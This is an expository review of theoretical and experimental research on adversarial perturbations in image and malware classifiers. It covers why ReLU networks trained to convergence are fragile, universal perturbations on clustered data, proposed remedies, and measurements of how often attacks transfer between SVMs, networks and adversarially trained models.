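Vardi and colleagues explain their result using the two networks with one unit per input. The offset of −1 keeps a unit inactive until an input comes close to the one it represents. Any perturbation shorter than 50 therefore affects only one unit and cannot switch it off. But the offsets account for nearly all of ‖θ‖² apart from the output weights, and a network without them can use much smaller weights. Each input is then exactly at the threshold of all the other units, so a short step can activate the 50 units of the opposite class at once. Merging the units of each class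 reduces the norm further and shortens the distance to the decision boundary to that of the linear classifier.

### A universal perturbation for every such network

Comparing three networks doesn't show where training ends. Vardi and colleagues prove that every network meeting the KKT conditions is fragile, under these assumptions about the m training inputs:

- Each input has length √d.
- The dot product of any two inputs is at most p in absolute value, and m ≤ (d + 1)/(3(p + 1)), so the inputs are nearly orthogonal.
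- Each class makes up at least a share c of the data.

Then, for some η > 0, the vector z = η Σ y_i x_i can flip the network's label for every training input, and its length is at most a constant times √(d/m)/c. Subtracting z takes the output at each positive input from 1 to −1 or lower, and adding z takes the output at each negative input from −1 to 1 or higher. If no dot product exceeds a fixed fraction of d, a network with one unit per input labels the same data correctly and withstands perturbations of length proportional to √d.

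The proof starts from the KKT conditions, which say that each hidden unit's weights are a combination of training inputs:

w_j = v_j Σ λ_i y_i s_ij x_i and b_j = v_j Σ λ_i y_i s_ij.

Here s_ij is 1 if unit j is active at x_i, 0 if it is inactive, and between 0 and 1 if it is exactly at the threshold. The weights λ_i are non-negative, and positive only where y_i N(x_i) = 1. The combination resembles w* = Σ α_i y_i x_i, and the argument resembles the proof of Theorem 4.

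Consider a positive input, and suppose for simplicity that every v_j is 1 or −1. Write u = Σ y_i x_i. The dot product of any y_q x_q with u contains one term equal to d and m − 1 terms that are each at least −p, so it is more than d − mp, which the assumption on m makes positive. For a unit with v_j = 1, w_j·u is therefore at least

(d − mp) Σ λ_q s_qj.

Moving the input along −u can't raise this unit's pre-activation. For a unit with v_j = −1, the sign reverses, so the same move raises the pre-activation, which lowers the network's output.

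A unit that is inactive at the input complicates this, because its output stays at zero until the total it receives becomes positive. Vardi and colleagues therefore split the move into two stages. They show that no unit with v_j = −1 is further than (p + 1) Σ λ_q s_qj below its threshold. The first stage, a move of (p + 1)/(d − mp) times u, brings all these units to their thresholds, and any further move lowers the network's output. The network must also output −1 at the negative training inputs, which requires these units to have large enough weights. That gives a lower bound on how fast the output falls in the second stage, and so an upper bound on the length needed to lower it by 2. They prove separately that the output at every training input is exactly 1 or −1 before the move.

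The vector z depends on the data but not on the network's width or starting weights. One short perturbation, with its sign set by the label, therefore transfers across all the training inputs and all networks that gradient flow might reach on the same data. The flat-boundary theorem assumes that the normals at different inputs lie in a small subspace, whereas here training produces the common direction.

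The theorem assumes that the inputs are nearly orthogonal. Random inputs in 10,000 dimensions have dot products of around 100, and the largest in a sample is several times that, so the theorem covers only about a dozen such inputs. Vardi and colleagues also prove a version in which only the inputs with outputs of exactly 1 or −1 must meet the assumptions, but it is hard to know in advance which data sets satisfy this condition.

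Experiments by Vardi and colleagues suggest that the effect extends well beyond what they proved. They trained networks on up to d^1.5 random inputs, for d between 100 and 1,000, and looked for one perturbation along Σ y_i x_i that flipped every input whose output was within 10% of the smallest. Those inputs made up at least 92% of the data, and the perturbation was still much shorter than √d. Varying the width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference. But to get close to the limit, they kept raising the learning rate until the loss fell below 10⁻³⁰, much lower than in ordinary training.

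The theorem covers only training inputs, and its perturbation need not transfer between networks trained on different data. The experiments used random labels, so there was nothing to learn that would generalize to new inputs. For two independent samples of such data, the sums Σ y_i x_i are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of 1/√d. Two runs of the same algorithm share a vulnerable direction only if their training data push both towards it.

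### Clusters and new inputs

Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) describe such data in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*. Inputs come from k clusters, and all inputs in a cluster share a label. The cluster means μ_j have length √d and are nearly orthogonal, and each feature has Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ ≤ 1. The training set must have at least k(ln d)² inputs, enough to include every cluster, and each class must contain at least a fraction c of the clusters.

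Networks that meet the KKT conditions then classify nearly all new inputs correctly. But with high probability over the training sample, a perturbation along Σ y_j μ_j, of length at most a constant times √(d/k)/c, flips the network's predictions on nearly all of these inputs. A network with one unit per cluster, w_j = 4μ_j/d and b_j = −2, is also accurate, but flipping its predictions takes a perturbation longer than √d/8.

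The direction now comes from the cluster means, so it is the same for networks trained on independent samples. The sums Σ y_i x_i of two samples show how the noise washes out. If each sample contains r inputs per cluster and the means are orthogonal, the cosine between the two sums is about

r/(r + σ²).

For σ = 1 this is 0.5 with one input per cluster and 0.91 with ten. It is 0.99 with the (ln d)² inputs per cluster that Frei and colleagues require (about 85 for d = 10,000). Theorem 7 also gave a direction that works against two classifiers trained on different samples, but finding it required knowing both classifiers, and the theorem gave no useful limit on the perturbation's length.

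This perturbation also does not change the true class. In the linear setting, a direction that works against every separator also changes the true score if the true classifier is one of the separators. Here the true class depends on which cluster an input belongs to, and when k is large, the perturbed input is still much closer to its own cluster than to any other. Frei and colleagues make the same point with nearest-neighbour classification, which is just as accurate on new inputs when the clusters are tight, but whose output changes only under a perturbation of size proportional to √d.

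The proof again uses the KKT conditions, but the intuition comes from the linear classifier with weights Σ y_j μ_j/d. This classifier labels almost all inputs correctly and is sensitive to movement along all k cluster means at once, whereas the robust network is sensitive only to the mean of the input's own cluster. A ReLU network could have either kind of sensitivity, and Frei and colleagues show that the KKT conditions make it sensitive to all k means.

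Ignoring constants, the perturbation's length relative to the input is 1/√k, so the data would need about 600 nearly orthogonal clusters to match the 4% limit that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used on photographs. This formula doesn't reflect how hard the theorem's assumptions are to meet in moderate dimensions. With σ = 1, even two orthogonal clusters satisfy them only when d exceeds about 1.4 million, though with σ = 0.01, 10,000 dimensions are enough for 26 orthogonal clusters. These conditions are sufficient but may not be necessary, so the theorem is better evidence for a mechanism than for the size of the effect in any real network.

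### What the hidden units learn

Frei and colleagues prove that the trained network is fragile but don't describe its form. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, conjecture that if the starting weights are small, training brings the network close to the third one in the table, which has one effective hidden unit per class, pointing along the average of that class's cluster centres. In their setup, the K centres are orthogonal and have length 1. They prove that this classifier withstands perturbations slightly shorter than 1/√K but fails against slightly longer ones if the clusters are tight enough.

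In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) prove the conjecture for ordinary ReLU networks in a closely related setting. They fix the output weights and train the rest by gradient descent from small random values. After a finite number of steps, the incoming weights of every hidden unit are close to a multiple of the sum of the cluster centres for that unit's class. A perturbation of size proportional to √(d/k) then makes the network misclassify almost every input. This removes one objection to the earlier theorems, which is that they describe only the limit of training and not when a network gets near it.

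Their proof requires the number of dimensions, d, to be at least of the order of k¹⁰, where k is the number of clusters. For ten clusters, that is ten billion dimensions if the constant is 1. But in their simulation with ten clusters and only 3,072 dimensions, the hidden units averaged the centres as predicted. They saw the same pattern on CIFAR-10 when they merged its ten classes into two and trained only the last two layers of a network on features from a pretrained one.

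### Changing the activation

Min and Vidal also propose a remedy. They replace the output of each hidden unit, σ(w·x), with

σ(w·x)^p/‖w‖^(p−1).

For p = 1, this is the ordinary ReLU. For an input x of length 1, it equals σ(w·x) multiplied by the (p − 1)th power of the cosine between w and x. A larger p therefore reduces a unit's response to inputs poorly aligned with w.

This changes which direction a unit learns. Min and Vidal analyse the early phase of training on the cluster centres themselves, when the weights are still small. A unit for the positive class turns towards a weighted sum of the centres that activate it, where a centre at cosine c has weight proportional to c^(p−1). If the unit has cosines c_1 > c_2 > 0 with two positive centres, then ln(c_1/c_2) changes at a rate proportional to

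c_1^(p−2) − c_2^(p−2).

For p = 1 the difference is negative, so the cosines even out and the unit moves towards the average. For p = 2 the ratio of the cosines stays fixed. For p = 3 the difference is positive, and the unit turns further towards the centre it is already closest to.

A network whose units each point at a single centre withstands perturbations up to about √2/2 for any p of at least 2. That is half the distance between two centres, so no classifier can do better when all the centres are exposed to attack. With 100 clusters, it is about seven times the 0.1 that the averaging network withstands. In 2024, Min and Vidal had proved this only for the idealised classifier. They conjectured that training finds this classifier for p from 3 up to some limit, and simulations with ten clusters supported the conjecture. Min and Vidal (2025), in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers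 for Orthonormal GMMs*, have since proved that gradient flow with a polynomial ReLU finds an optimally robust classifier for Gaussian clusters with orthonormal centres, without training on adversarial examples.

The remedy makes shared perturbations longer but doesn't eliminate them. Adding slightly more than one negative centre flips an input at any positive centre, because the unit for that negative centre then responds more strongly than the unit for the input's own centre. This perturbation is about as long as the inputs, so it hardly counts as adversarial. Each cluster still has shorter perturbations, but they no longer work on other clusters. For example, moving μ_1 slightly more than halfway to a negative centre flips its label, but adding the same displacement to another positive centre does not. Perturbations still transfer between networks that learn the same centres, because these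 networks have nearly the same boundary.

The benefits are less well understood on real images. Min and Vidal trained networks to tell even from odd handwritten digits, which makes each digit a natural cluster within its class. Larger values of p made the networks more robust and slightly more accurate, but the hidden units did not learn individual digits, so the theory doesn't explain the gain. Min and Vidal measured a more varied set of hidden features and suspect that this variety produces the gain. Larger values of p also improved robustness and accuracy on photographs from Caltech256, where they used features from a pre-trained network and sorted the 256 classes into 10 arbitrary groups.

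### Changing the labels

Li and colleagues keep the ReLU but change the labels. They prove that if each training input is labelled with its cluster rather than its class, gradient descent makes each hidden unit learn a single cluster centre. Summing the predicted cluster probabilities within each class gives a two-class classifier that withstands perturbations of size proportional to √d, which is the best possible order.

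Finer labels alone do not guarantee robustness. Li and colleagues construct another network that identifies every cluster almost perfectly, but whose units still contain the sum of all the cluster centres in their class. A perturbation of size proportional to √(d/k) makes it misclassify. Gradient descent happens to avoid this solution, so the same tendency of training produces a fragile network from two labels and a robust one from k labels.

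To test this on deeper networks, they trained ResNet18 from scratch on odd against even digits, and on CIFAR-10 with its classes merged into two groups of five. On both data sets, networks trained on the original ten labels were more robust at the two-label task than networks trained on only two.

Detailed labels aren't always enough to prevent universal perturbations, though, since the ImageNet networks of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues distinguished 1,000 categories and still had them. A network could also average features within a category, for example across the poses and backgrounds of one breed of dog. Li and colleagues conjecture that real networks combine features in more complicated ways than simple averaging, but their theorems cover only two-layer networks and data in orthogonal clusters.

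## How often do perturbations transfer in experiments?

The theorems about training assume clustered or nearly orthogonal inputs, so they give no transfer rates for real images. Charles and colleagues measured transfer between linear SVMs and small networks on handwritten digits. Later experiments cover more kinds of classifiers and include malware and photographs.

### SVMs and networks on handwritten digits

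Charles and colleagues trained 50 linear SVMs and 50 neural networks, each on 10,000 randomly chosen MNIST training images. The networks all had the same moderately sized architecture. For each classifier, they took 1,000 random test images and perturbed each one in 40 small steps that raised that classifier's loss, while keeping every pixel within a fixed limit of its original value. They used 40 limits, from 0.01 to 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. At each limit, this produced 50,000 images perturbed using the SVMs and 50,000 perturbed using the networks. They added 50,000 random perturbations as a control, then measured every classifier's accuracy on all three sets.

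Random noise had little effect on either SVMs or networks. Attacks computed on SVMs were the most effective against SVMs. Attacks computed on networks fooled SVMs less often, but still did much better than noise. Against networks, attacks computed on other networks often worked, whereas those computed on SVMs did only slightly better than noise.

The 50,000 SVM attacks include 1,000 computed on the SVM being tested, but these can account for at most 2 percentage points of its lost accuracy. The training sets also overlap, because two random samples of 10,000 from MNIST's 60,000 training images share about 1,670. This overlap makes the classifiers a little more alike than independent samples would.

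Charles and colleagues don't specify how they drew the noise. If they drew each pixel's change uniformly between the two limits, the noise was only about 58% as long as a perturbation that changes every pixel by the full limit. SVM attacks could then have done slightly better than noise against networks partly because they were longer. The largest limits are also too high for an attack meant to go unnoticed. At 0.40, an attacker can raise the black pixels to 0.4 and lower the white ones to 0.6, which leaves a faint grey digit.

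Charles and colleagues take the transfer between SVMs as support for Theorem 7, but the experiment hardly tests it. The theorem guarantees only that a shared direction exists, but the attacks follow the gradient of the surrogate's loss instead of the theorem's max-margin direction. Theorem 7 would still hold if every SVM attack had failed against the other SVMs, as the best attack on A fails against B in the toy data. The experiment does support the claim that SVMs trained on similar samples of digits have weights similar enough for an attack on one to work on another, which the theorem doesn't guarantee.

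The experiment also doesn't measure transfer across inputs, because Charles and colleagues gave each image its own perturbation and never added it to a different image. A direct test would move many images along a single max-margin direction and record how far each image must move before each classifier labels it differently.

The weak transfer from SVMs to networks is consistent with the earlier result that the max-margin direction can fail against a network with a convex decision region. However, that result concerns a different direction and a special kind of network.

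### Gradient alignment

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, break the success of a transferred attack into factors that can be measured separately. They define transferability as the target's loss on the perturbed input. For a small perturbation, this loss changes almost linearly. Let g be the gradient of the target's loss at the input, and ĝ the gradient of the surrogate's loss. The best perturbation of Euclidean length ε against the surrogate is εĝ/‖ĝ‖, and it raises the target's loss by about

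ε(ĝ·g)/‖ĝ‖ = ε‖g‖R,

where R is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients.

An attacker who knows the target can reach R = 1, so the gradient alignment R is the fraction of the best possible increase in loss that an attacker achieves with a surrogate. The size of the target's gradient, ‖g‖, determines how large that best increase is.

The third measure is the variability of the loss, or how much the surrogate's loss at a given point changes when the surrogate is trained on a different sample. If the loss varies a lot, the attack may climb to a peak that exists only in that surrogate's loss.

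For linear classifiers the formula is exact. The attacks maximise −y times the score, so R is the cosine between the two normals. The gradient's size is ‖w‖, which is informative only if training fixes the scale of the scores, as it does for an SVM. Demontis and colleagues therefore compare gradient sizes only between classifiers trained with the same algorithm. In their digit experiment, a weakly regularised logistic regression had the largest gradients but was not the easiest classifier to fool.

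That experiment used the MNIST 8s and 9s. The surrogate and the target learned from separate sets of 5,900 images each, and the attacker never queried the target. Demontis and colleagues used six learning algorithms: linear SVMs, SVMs with curved boundaries, logistic regression, ridge classifiers (another linear method), neural networks and random forests, which combine many decision trees. They trained a low-complexity and a high-complexity version with each algorithm, choosing settings that gave similar accuracy on clean digits. For linear SVMs, the settings were C = 0.01 and C = 100. The attacks used the whole permitted length, up to 5, to make the surrogate as confident as possible in the wrong label, rather than stopping at its boundary.

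The high-complexity versions had larger gradients and were easier to fool directly, but the low-complexity versions were better surrogates. Both differences had p-values below 0.01 for all five algorithms that allow gradient attacks (random forests don't). Each test compared ten repetitions, and all ten must agree to give a p-value that low, since nine out of ten would give 0.02. The repetitions reshuffle the same pool of digits, so they are less independent than the test assumes. The p-values also don't measure how large the differences are. Attacks from low-complexity surrogates transferred about as well when the surrogates learned from only a fifth of the data, or 1,180 images.

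The same pattern appeared on DREBIN, a collection of about 5,000 malicious and 120,000 legitimate Android apps. Each input is a list of yes/no features, such as the permissions an app requests. The attacker could add up to 30 features but not remove any, so that the malware would keep working. Perturbations computed on low-complexity surrogates transferred better, with p-values of 0.02 for logistic regression and neural networks, and below 0.01 for the other three algorithms.

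Gradient alignment predicted transfer well in two comparisons. It correlated with the similarity between the perturbations computed on the surrogate and on the target, though this correlation is nearly guaranteed for linear classifiers because the best perturbation points along the gradient. More usefully, the ratio of the target's error under the transferred attack to its error under a direct attack also rose significantly with alignment. An attacker can't measure alignment without access to the target, but a defender can use it to compare possible surrogates without running any attack.

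Some attacks transferred for reasons unrelated to shared directions. Small perturbations computed on most of the surrogates could fool the random forests trained on digits. Demontis and colleagues inspected the trees and found one that labeled a digit by checking whether a certain pixel exceeded 0.002. The attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028, but random noise would often cross such a threshold too. The forests were much more robust on the malware data, where an attack changes only a few features.

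Demontis and colleagues also studied poisoning attacks, which alter the training data instead of the input, on digits and face photographs. For these attacks, the best surrogates were generally about as complex as the target, so the advice to choose a simple surrogate applies only to perturbed inputs.

### Do attacks pass from complex classifiers to simple ones?

Charles and colleagues conclude that attacks transfer more easily from complex classifiers to simple ones, but leave open whether this holds in general. Demontis and colleagues recommend simple surrogates. The two groups use different notions of complexity, so their conclusions do not necessarily conflict. Charles and colleagues compare linear SVMs with neural networks. Demontis and colleagues vary how closely a single learning algorithm is allowed to fit its data, and warn against comparing complexity between algorithms. They count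 a linear SVM with C = 100 as complex, although its boundary is as flat as any other linear SVM's.

The geometry of linear classifiers suggests why strong regularisation helps a surrogate. Tanay and Griffin found that strong regularisation keeps an SVM's normal close to the difference between the class means, while weak regularisation lets the normal tilt to fit the particular sample. The class means hardly change from one large sample to another, so a strongly regularised normal mostly reflects what the samples have in common.

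A simple surrogate also has a drawback, because fooling it takes a larger perturbation. Demontis and colleagues had to change digits more to evade low-complexity SVMs than to evade high-complexity ones. The difference of means points towards the other class, so some of the improved transfer may come from making an 8 look more like a 9.

The average over targets also somewhat favours linear surrogates, because six of the twelve classifiers in the digit experiment are linear. A surrogate can therefore do well on average without being particularly good against networks, which is consistent with the weak transfer from SVMs to networks that Charles and colleagues found.

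When small Euclidean perturbations transfer more easily in one direction than the other, the difference must come from the targets, because gradient alignment (the cosine between the two classifiers' gradients) is the same whichever classifier is the surrogate. If an input is closer to the SVM's boundary than to the network's, the same alignment can be enough to fool the SVM but not the network. This is consistent with Demontis and colleagues, who found that nonlinear classifiers tended to be harder to fool than linear ones. On this account, attacks transfer more easily from resistant classifiers to vulnerable ones, and complexity matters only through its effect on resistance.

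However, Charles and colleagues limited the change to each pixel, and under such a limit attacks can transfer in only one direction even between two linear classifiers. Suppose P has weights (1, −2), Q has weights (3, 1), and both correctly label an input +1. The best attack on P changes the two pixels by (−c, +c), which lowers P's score by 3c and Q's by 2c, so it transfers. The best attack on Q changes them by (−c, −c), which lowers Q's score by 4c but raises P's by c, so it never transfers. The cosine of the angle between the two weight vectors is positive (0.14), so attacks limited by Euclidean length would transfer both ways. The asymmetry on digits may therefore have several causes, and the experiment can't separate them.

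### From a deep network to hand-made features

Many older image classifiers first compute hand-designed features from the pixels, then apply an SVM or another simple classifier to those features. *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms* (Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues, 2026) tests whether attacks on a deep network also fool classifiers of this kind. The features are histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), which record how strongly edges run in each direction within small cells of an image. An SVM on these features is linear in the features but not in the pixels, so Theorem 4 gives a shared direction in feature space that may not correspond to any single change to the pixels.

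The surrogate was VGG16, a convolutional network fine-tuned on CIFAR-10. The attacks on it used either one step, which changes every pixel by the full limit, or ten smaller steps. The limit on each pixel's change was 4/255 of the pixel range in seven feature settings and 8/255 in an eighth. At the smaller limit, the single-step attack reduced the linear SVM's accuracy by between 7 and 17 percentage points. In the setting with the best clean accuracy, the SVM's accuracy fell from 49.7% to 36.1%. At the larger limit, it fell from 41.2% to 17.7%, compared with 10% for random guessing.

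Hsain and colleagues conclude that hand-made features offer no protection, because the classifiers using them lost at least as large a share of their accuracy as AlexNet, another convolutional network, did under the same attack. AlexNet fell from 90% to 77%, losing 14% of its original accuracy, while the linear SVM in its best setting lost 27%. In percentage points the losses were almost equal, at 13 for AlexNet and 13.6 for the SVM, so the SVM's larger relative loss comes mostly from its lower starting accuracy.

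A more serious problem is that Hsain and colleagues perturbed the same images they had trained the classifiers on, and some of the classifiers had partly memorised those images. The table compares their accuracy at the 4/255 limit with their accuracy on new images, which Hsain and colleagues estimated by cross-validation when tuning the classifiers in the same feature setting.

| Classifier on HOG features | New images, clean | Training images, clean | Training images, single-step attack | Training images, ten-step attack |
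|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 41.3% | 42.0% | 27.4% | 32.5% |
| SVM with a curved boundary | 33.4% | 74.3% | 31.0% | 43.2% |
| Three nearest neighbours | 26.9% | 54.3% | 30.4% | 37.0% |
| Decision tree | 23.4% | 35.2% | 20.8% | 23.4% |

The attack seems to affect the curved SVM most, but it lowers the accuracy of both that SVM and the nearest-neighbour classifier only to roughly what they achieve on new, clean images. Any change that made the images unfamiliar might have had a similar effect, and the study has no random-noise control to rule this out. The linear SVM's drop of nearly 15 points is better evidence because memorisation can't explain it, as this classifier was about equally accurate on new and training images.

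The single-step attack did more damage than the ten-step attack for every classifier in every feature setting, although the ten-step attack was much stronger against VGG16 itself, reducing its accuracy to 1%, compared with 18% for the single-step attack. Hsain and colleagues suggest that the extra steps exploit details of VGG16 that the HOG features discard. Another possible reason is that the single-step perturbation is longer, since it changes every pixel by the full amount allowed, while the ten-step attack may change some pixels by less.

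The size of the perturbations is also somewhat uncertain. The study reports an average cosine of 0.83 between original and perturbed images at the 8/255 limit. For photographs of ordinary brightness, a change that small should leave the cosine above 0.99. Either the perturbations exceeded the stated limit, or the cosine was computed on something other than the raw pixels.

Hsain and colleagues used one data set and one surrogate, and didn't repeat the runs. A small neural network trained twice on the same clean features reached 48.5% in one run and 42.0% in the other, so differences of a few points between settings may be due to chance. The study supports transfer from networks to SVMs, but it doesn't test the asymmetry, because Hsain and colleagues didn't attack the SVMs and test the resulting perturbations on VGG16.

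### Adversarially trained classifiers

If attacks transfer from resistant classifiers to vulnerable ones, they should transfer from a resistant version of a network to an ordinary version of it. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared such versions of four image architectures (ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-B, ViT-B and Swin-B) in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*. The resistant versions were trained on adversarial examples. The attacks used 500 photographs that all the compared classifiers labeled correctly, and took ten gradient steps, changing each pixel by at most 4/255.

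Perturbations computed on the adversarially trained ResNet-50 fooled the ordinary ResNet-50 on 5.6% of the photographs. Perturbations computed on the ordinary network fooled the adversarially trained one on 0.4%, or 2 photographs out of 500. The first-order formula can explain this asymmetry. Adversarial training leaves a network with gradients much closer to zero, so the same perturbation changes its loss less. A difference in capacity can't explain it, because the two networks have the same architecture.

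Wang and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether adversarial training makes different classifiers vulnerable in the same places. They replaced each gradient with a map that records only whether each entry is positive, negative or too small to count (less than 0.00001 in size), and averaged the cosine between two classifiers' maps over 100 photographs. The average was close to zero when either classifier was ordinary, and positive for every pair of adversarially trained classifiers. Unlike the alignment R, this measure doesn't reflect how strongly a classifier responds to each pixel, and it depends on the cutoff.

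Transfer was also higher among the adversarially trained classifiers:

| Surrogate and targets | Fooled at 4/255 | Fooled at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50, against the other three ordinary networks | 2.8% | 6.2% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50, against the other three adversarially trained networks | 4.5% | 36.9% |
| All 12 pairs of adversarially trained networks | 5.8% | 37.2% |

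At the smaller limit, the two ResNet-50 rows differ by only about 8 photographs in 500. But adversarially trained networks are also hard to fool directly. Attacks on the target itself succeeded on 14% to 42% of the photographs, depending on the network. Transferred attacks succeeded 10% to 32% as often as direct ones, averaging 18%. Direct attacks on the ordinary ResNet-50 succeeded on every photograph. If the other ordinary networks are about as easy to fool, attacks transferred between them succeed only about 3% as often as direct ones.

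The study's subtitle, *One Breach Exposes the Family*, is too strong for these classifiers at 4/255, where about 94% of labels remain correct after a transferred attack. The transfer rate is much higher at 16/255, but Wang and colleagues give this result less weight because large perturbations can damage an image for any classifier. Perturbation size can't be the whole explanation, since perturbations from the ordinary ResNet-50 had the same size limit and rarely transferred.

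The vulnerability may not be specific to adversarially trained networks. At 16/255, perturbations computed on the adversarially trained Swin-B fooled the four ordinary networks on an average of 78.5% of the photographs, about twice the rate among adversarially trained networks. Perturbations from resistant surrogates seem to transfer widely, and they succeed most often against targets that are easy to fool.

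Wang and colleagues also tried OPS, an attack designed for transfer. Among adversarially trained networks at 4/255, its transfer rate averaged 5.9%, almost the same as the plain attack's, and they infer that shared sensitivity matters more than the design of the attack. But OPS transferred about as often as the plain attack despite fooling its own surrogates much less often. With ConvNeXt-B as the surrogate, it fooled ConvNeXt-B on 4.4% of the photographs but ViT-B on 9.6%. At 16/255, OPS also transferred more often than the plain attack (48.5% compared with 37.2%). The design of the attack therefore still affects how often it transfers, even between classifiers whose sensitive regions overlap.

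## When do perturbations fail to transfer?

Attacks that always fooled the ordinary ResNet-50 of Wang and colleagues rarely fooled other ordinary networks. Classifiers can thus be accurate and easy to fool without being fooled by many of the same perturbations. Tramèr and colleagues had already shown in 2017 that this is possible in principle. They constructed a task on which attacks on one model need not transfer to another, even though both have low error and are easy to fool. They also measured how much ordinary models have in common.

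### Counting the shared directions

For a small perturbation r, a network's loss rises by about r·g, where g is the gradient of the loss at the input. Suppose that a rise of a is enough to change the label and that perturbations can have length up to ε. A perturbation of the full length then works if its cosine with g is at least a/(ε‖g‖). At most 1/c² perpendicular directions can have a cosine of c or more with the same vector, so the number of perpendicular directions that work is at most

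(ε‖g‖/a)².

(Tramèr and colleagues print the fraction upside down when they apply this rule, and conclude that the number rises with a and falls with ε. The opposite is true.)

To reach the limit, they choose k perpendicular unit vectors that each have a cosine of 1/√k with the gradient. They don't know in advance how much the loss must rise to change the label, so they try several values and keep the set with the most perturbations that fool the surrogate. They then test those perturbations on a second network. The table gives their averages for handwritten digits, with perturbations of length up to 5. The transfer rate is for a single attack per input, and is calculated only on digits that both networks label correctly and that the surrogate mislabels after the attack.

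| Networks and method | Transfer rate | Perpendicular directions that fool the surrogate | Directions that also fool the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, sharing the gradient | 94% | 44.3 | 24.9 |
| Convolutional, sharing the gradient | 69% | 15.2 | 2.2 |
| Fully connected, convex optimization | 17% | 2.6 | 0.45 |

The convex optimization method searches only the region around the input where the network is exactly linear. It can find smaller perturbations, but on 70% of the inputs none of them transferred.

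Tramèr and colleagues summarise their result as a shared space of about 25 dimensions, but that figure is for one pair of fully connected networks and perturbations of length 5. For the convolutional networks it is about 2. By the formula above, halving the permitted length would cut the number of directions that fool the surrogate to about a quarter. A length of 5 is large for these digits, since Tanay and Griffin's perturbations of length 4.6 were plainly visible.

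The word "space" is also slightly misleading. To first order, −r lowers the loss whenever r raises it, so half of the space spanned by these directions should be useless to an attacker. Combinations with non-negative weights work. If the weights c_i give a vector of length 1, they sum to at least 1, so the vector's cosine with the gradient, (c_1 + … + c_k)/√k, is at least 1/√k. The successful directions therefore fill a cone. Tramèr and colleagues report that random perturbations from the space fooled the fully connected surrogate 99% of the time and the target 89% of the time, so they presumably drew the perturbations from such combinations.

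### Could the overlap be chance?

Tramèr and colleagues argue that larger adversarial subspaces are more likely to intersect. In three-dimensional space, two planes through the origin always share a line, but two random lines through the origin almost never coincide. Two randomly oriented subspaces of a d-dimensional space share a direction only if their dimensions add up to more than d. Amelunxen, Lotz and colleagues (2013) prove in *Living on the edge* that convex cones follow nearly the same rule, given a suitable definition of a cone's dimension, except that either outcome is possible when the sum of the dimensions is close to d.

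Two random 44-dimensional subspaces of the 784-dimensional space of digits would share no direction, because their dimensions add up to only 88. When 44 orthogonal directions are equally aligned with the surrogate's gradient, each has a cosine of about 0.15 with it. If the target's gradient were unrelated to the surrogate's, the chance that a given direction had a cosine that large with the target's gradient would be roughly 1 in 100,000. More than half of the directions transferred, so the two networks must have learned something similar.

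However, the 44 directions are only a sample of the perturbations that work against the surrogate. Every direction within about 81 degrees of the surrogate's gradient has a cosine of at least 0.15 with it. These directions form a cone, and two cones this wide overlap even if the two gradients are perpendicular, so it is easy to guarantee that some perturbation fools both networks. The experiment shows that directions chosen from the surrogate alone often work against the target, which is more useful to an attacker.

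### How far apart are two boundaries?

Tramèr and colleagues also measured how close the decision boundaries of different models are to each other. From each test input, they moved in a straight line towards the nearest test input of another class, towards an adversarial example computed on one model, or towards a random input that the model puts in another class. They recorded the distance along each line to each model's boundary. The inter-boundary distance is the difference between the two models' distances.

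This measure depends heavily on the direction. Between A and B in the toy data, it is zero for a move straight down from (0, 1) but infinite for a move opposite to A's normal.

Tramèr and colleagues compared logistic regression, an SVM and a neural network on digits and on Android malware. For most pairs of models, in all three directions they measured, the two boundaries were closer to each other than to the input. From a typical digit, for example, logistic regression's boundary was about 4 away in the direction of the nearest digit of another class, and the other models' boundaries lay within 1 of it. The main exception was attacks on the SVM, where the boundaries were much farther apart. They suspect this is because their SVM trained a separate classifier for each digit against all the others.

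If the boundaries are close together, a perturbation transfers once it goes slightly past the surrogate's boundary. In one experiment with two networks, the surrogate's boundary was 1.64 away in the adversarial direction, and the target's was another 0.32 away on average. When the target was adversarially trained, the gap grew to 0.63. The total distance of 2.27 was still well below the permitted length of 5, so most attacks went far enough to fool the adversarially trained network too. The gap between boundaries also explains why minimal perturbations transferred weakly for Szegedy and colleagues, and why lengthening them helped.

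Tramèr and colleagues infer that adversarial training barely moves the decision boundary and mostly hides the gradient from an attacker. This may be true of the training methods they tested, but it isn't true in general. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, perturbations made using an ordinary ResNet-50 almost never fooled the adversarially trained version, though those perturbations were also much smaller.

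### When does the difference of class means transfer?

Perturbing an input by the difference between the class means lowers its score under every linear separator, because that difference lies in the cone of differences between opposite-class points. Tramèr and colleagues give a condition under which the same perturbation also works against nonlinear models. They write a classifier as f(x) = w·φ(x) + b, where φ turns the input into features and w has length 1. For a quadratic classifier, φ contains the products of pairs of pixels, and for a neural network, φ is everything before the last layer.

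Let δ be half the difference between the class means of φ(x), and let Δ be the cosine between w and δ. The attacker shifts each input by a length ε towards the other class along the difference of means in the input space. This changes the features by

−ysδ + tδ′,

where δ′ is perpendicular to δ and equally long. The number s measures how far the features move towards the other class, and t measures how far they move sideways. Both can vary from input to input.

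Suppose that the classes are balanced and that the classifier makes no mistakes. The average of yf(x) is then half the difference between the average scores of the two classes, which is w·δ = Δ‖δ‖. The movement towards the other class lowers yf(x) by sΔ‖δ‖. The sideways movement can raise it again, but by no more than |t|√(1 − Δ²)‖δ‖. The average therefore falls to zero or below if

average of s ≥ 1 + (√(1 − Δ²)/Δ) × average of |t|.

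Some inputs must then reach or cross the boundary. If the classifier makes mistakes, the argument holds only with some slack, which is small when Δ is much larger than the error rate. For a linear classifier on pixels, t is zero and s is ε divided by half the distance between the class means, so a shift of half that distance meets the condition.

The published theorem has 1 − Δ where it should have √(1 − Δ²), which makes the condition too easy to meet. For the quadratic classifier in the table below, the factor in front of |t| should be 1.69, not 0.96. Tramèr and colleagues report that the quadratic classifier and the fully connected network meet their condition, but they don't give s and t, so it is unclear whether the two models meet the corrected condition.

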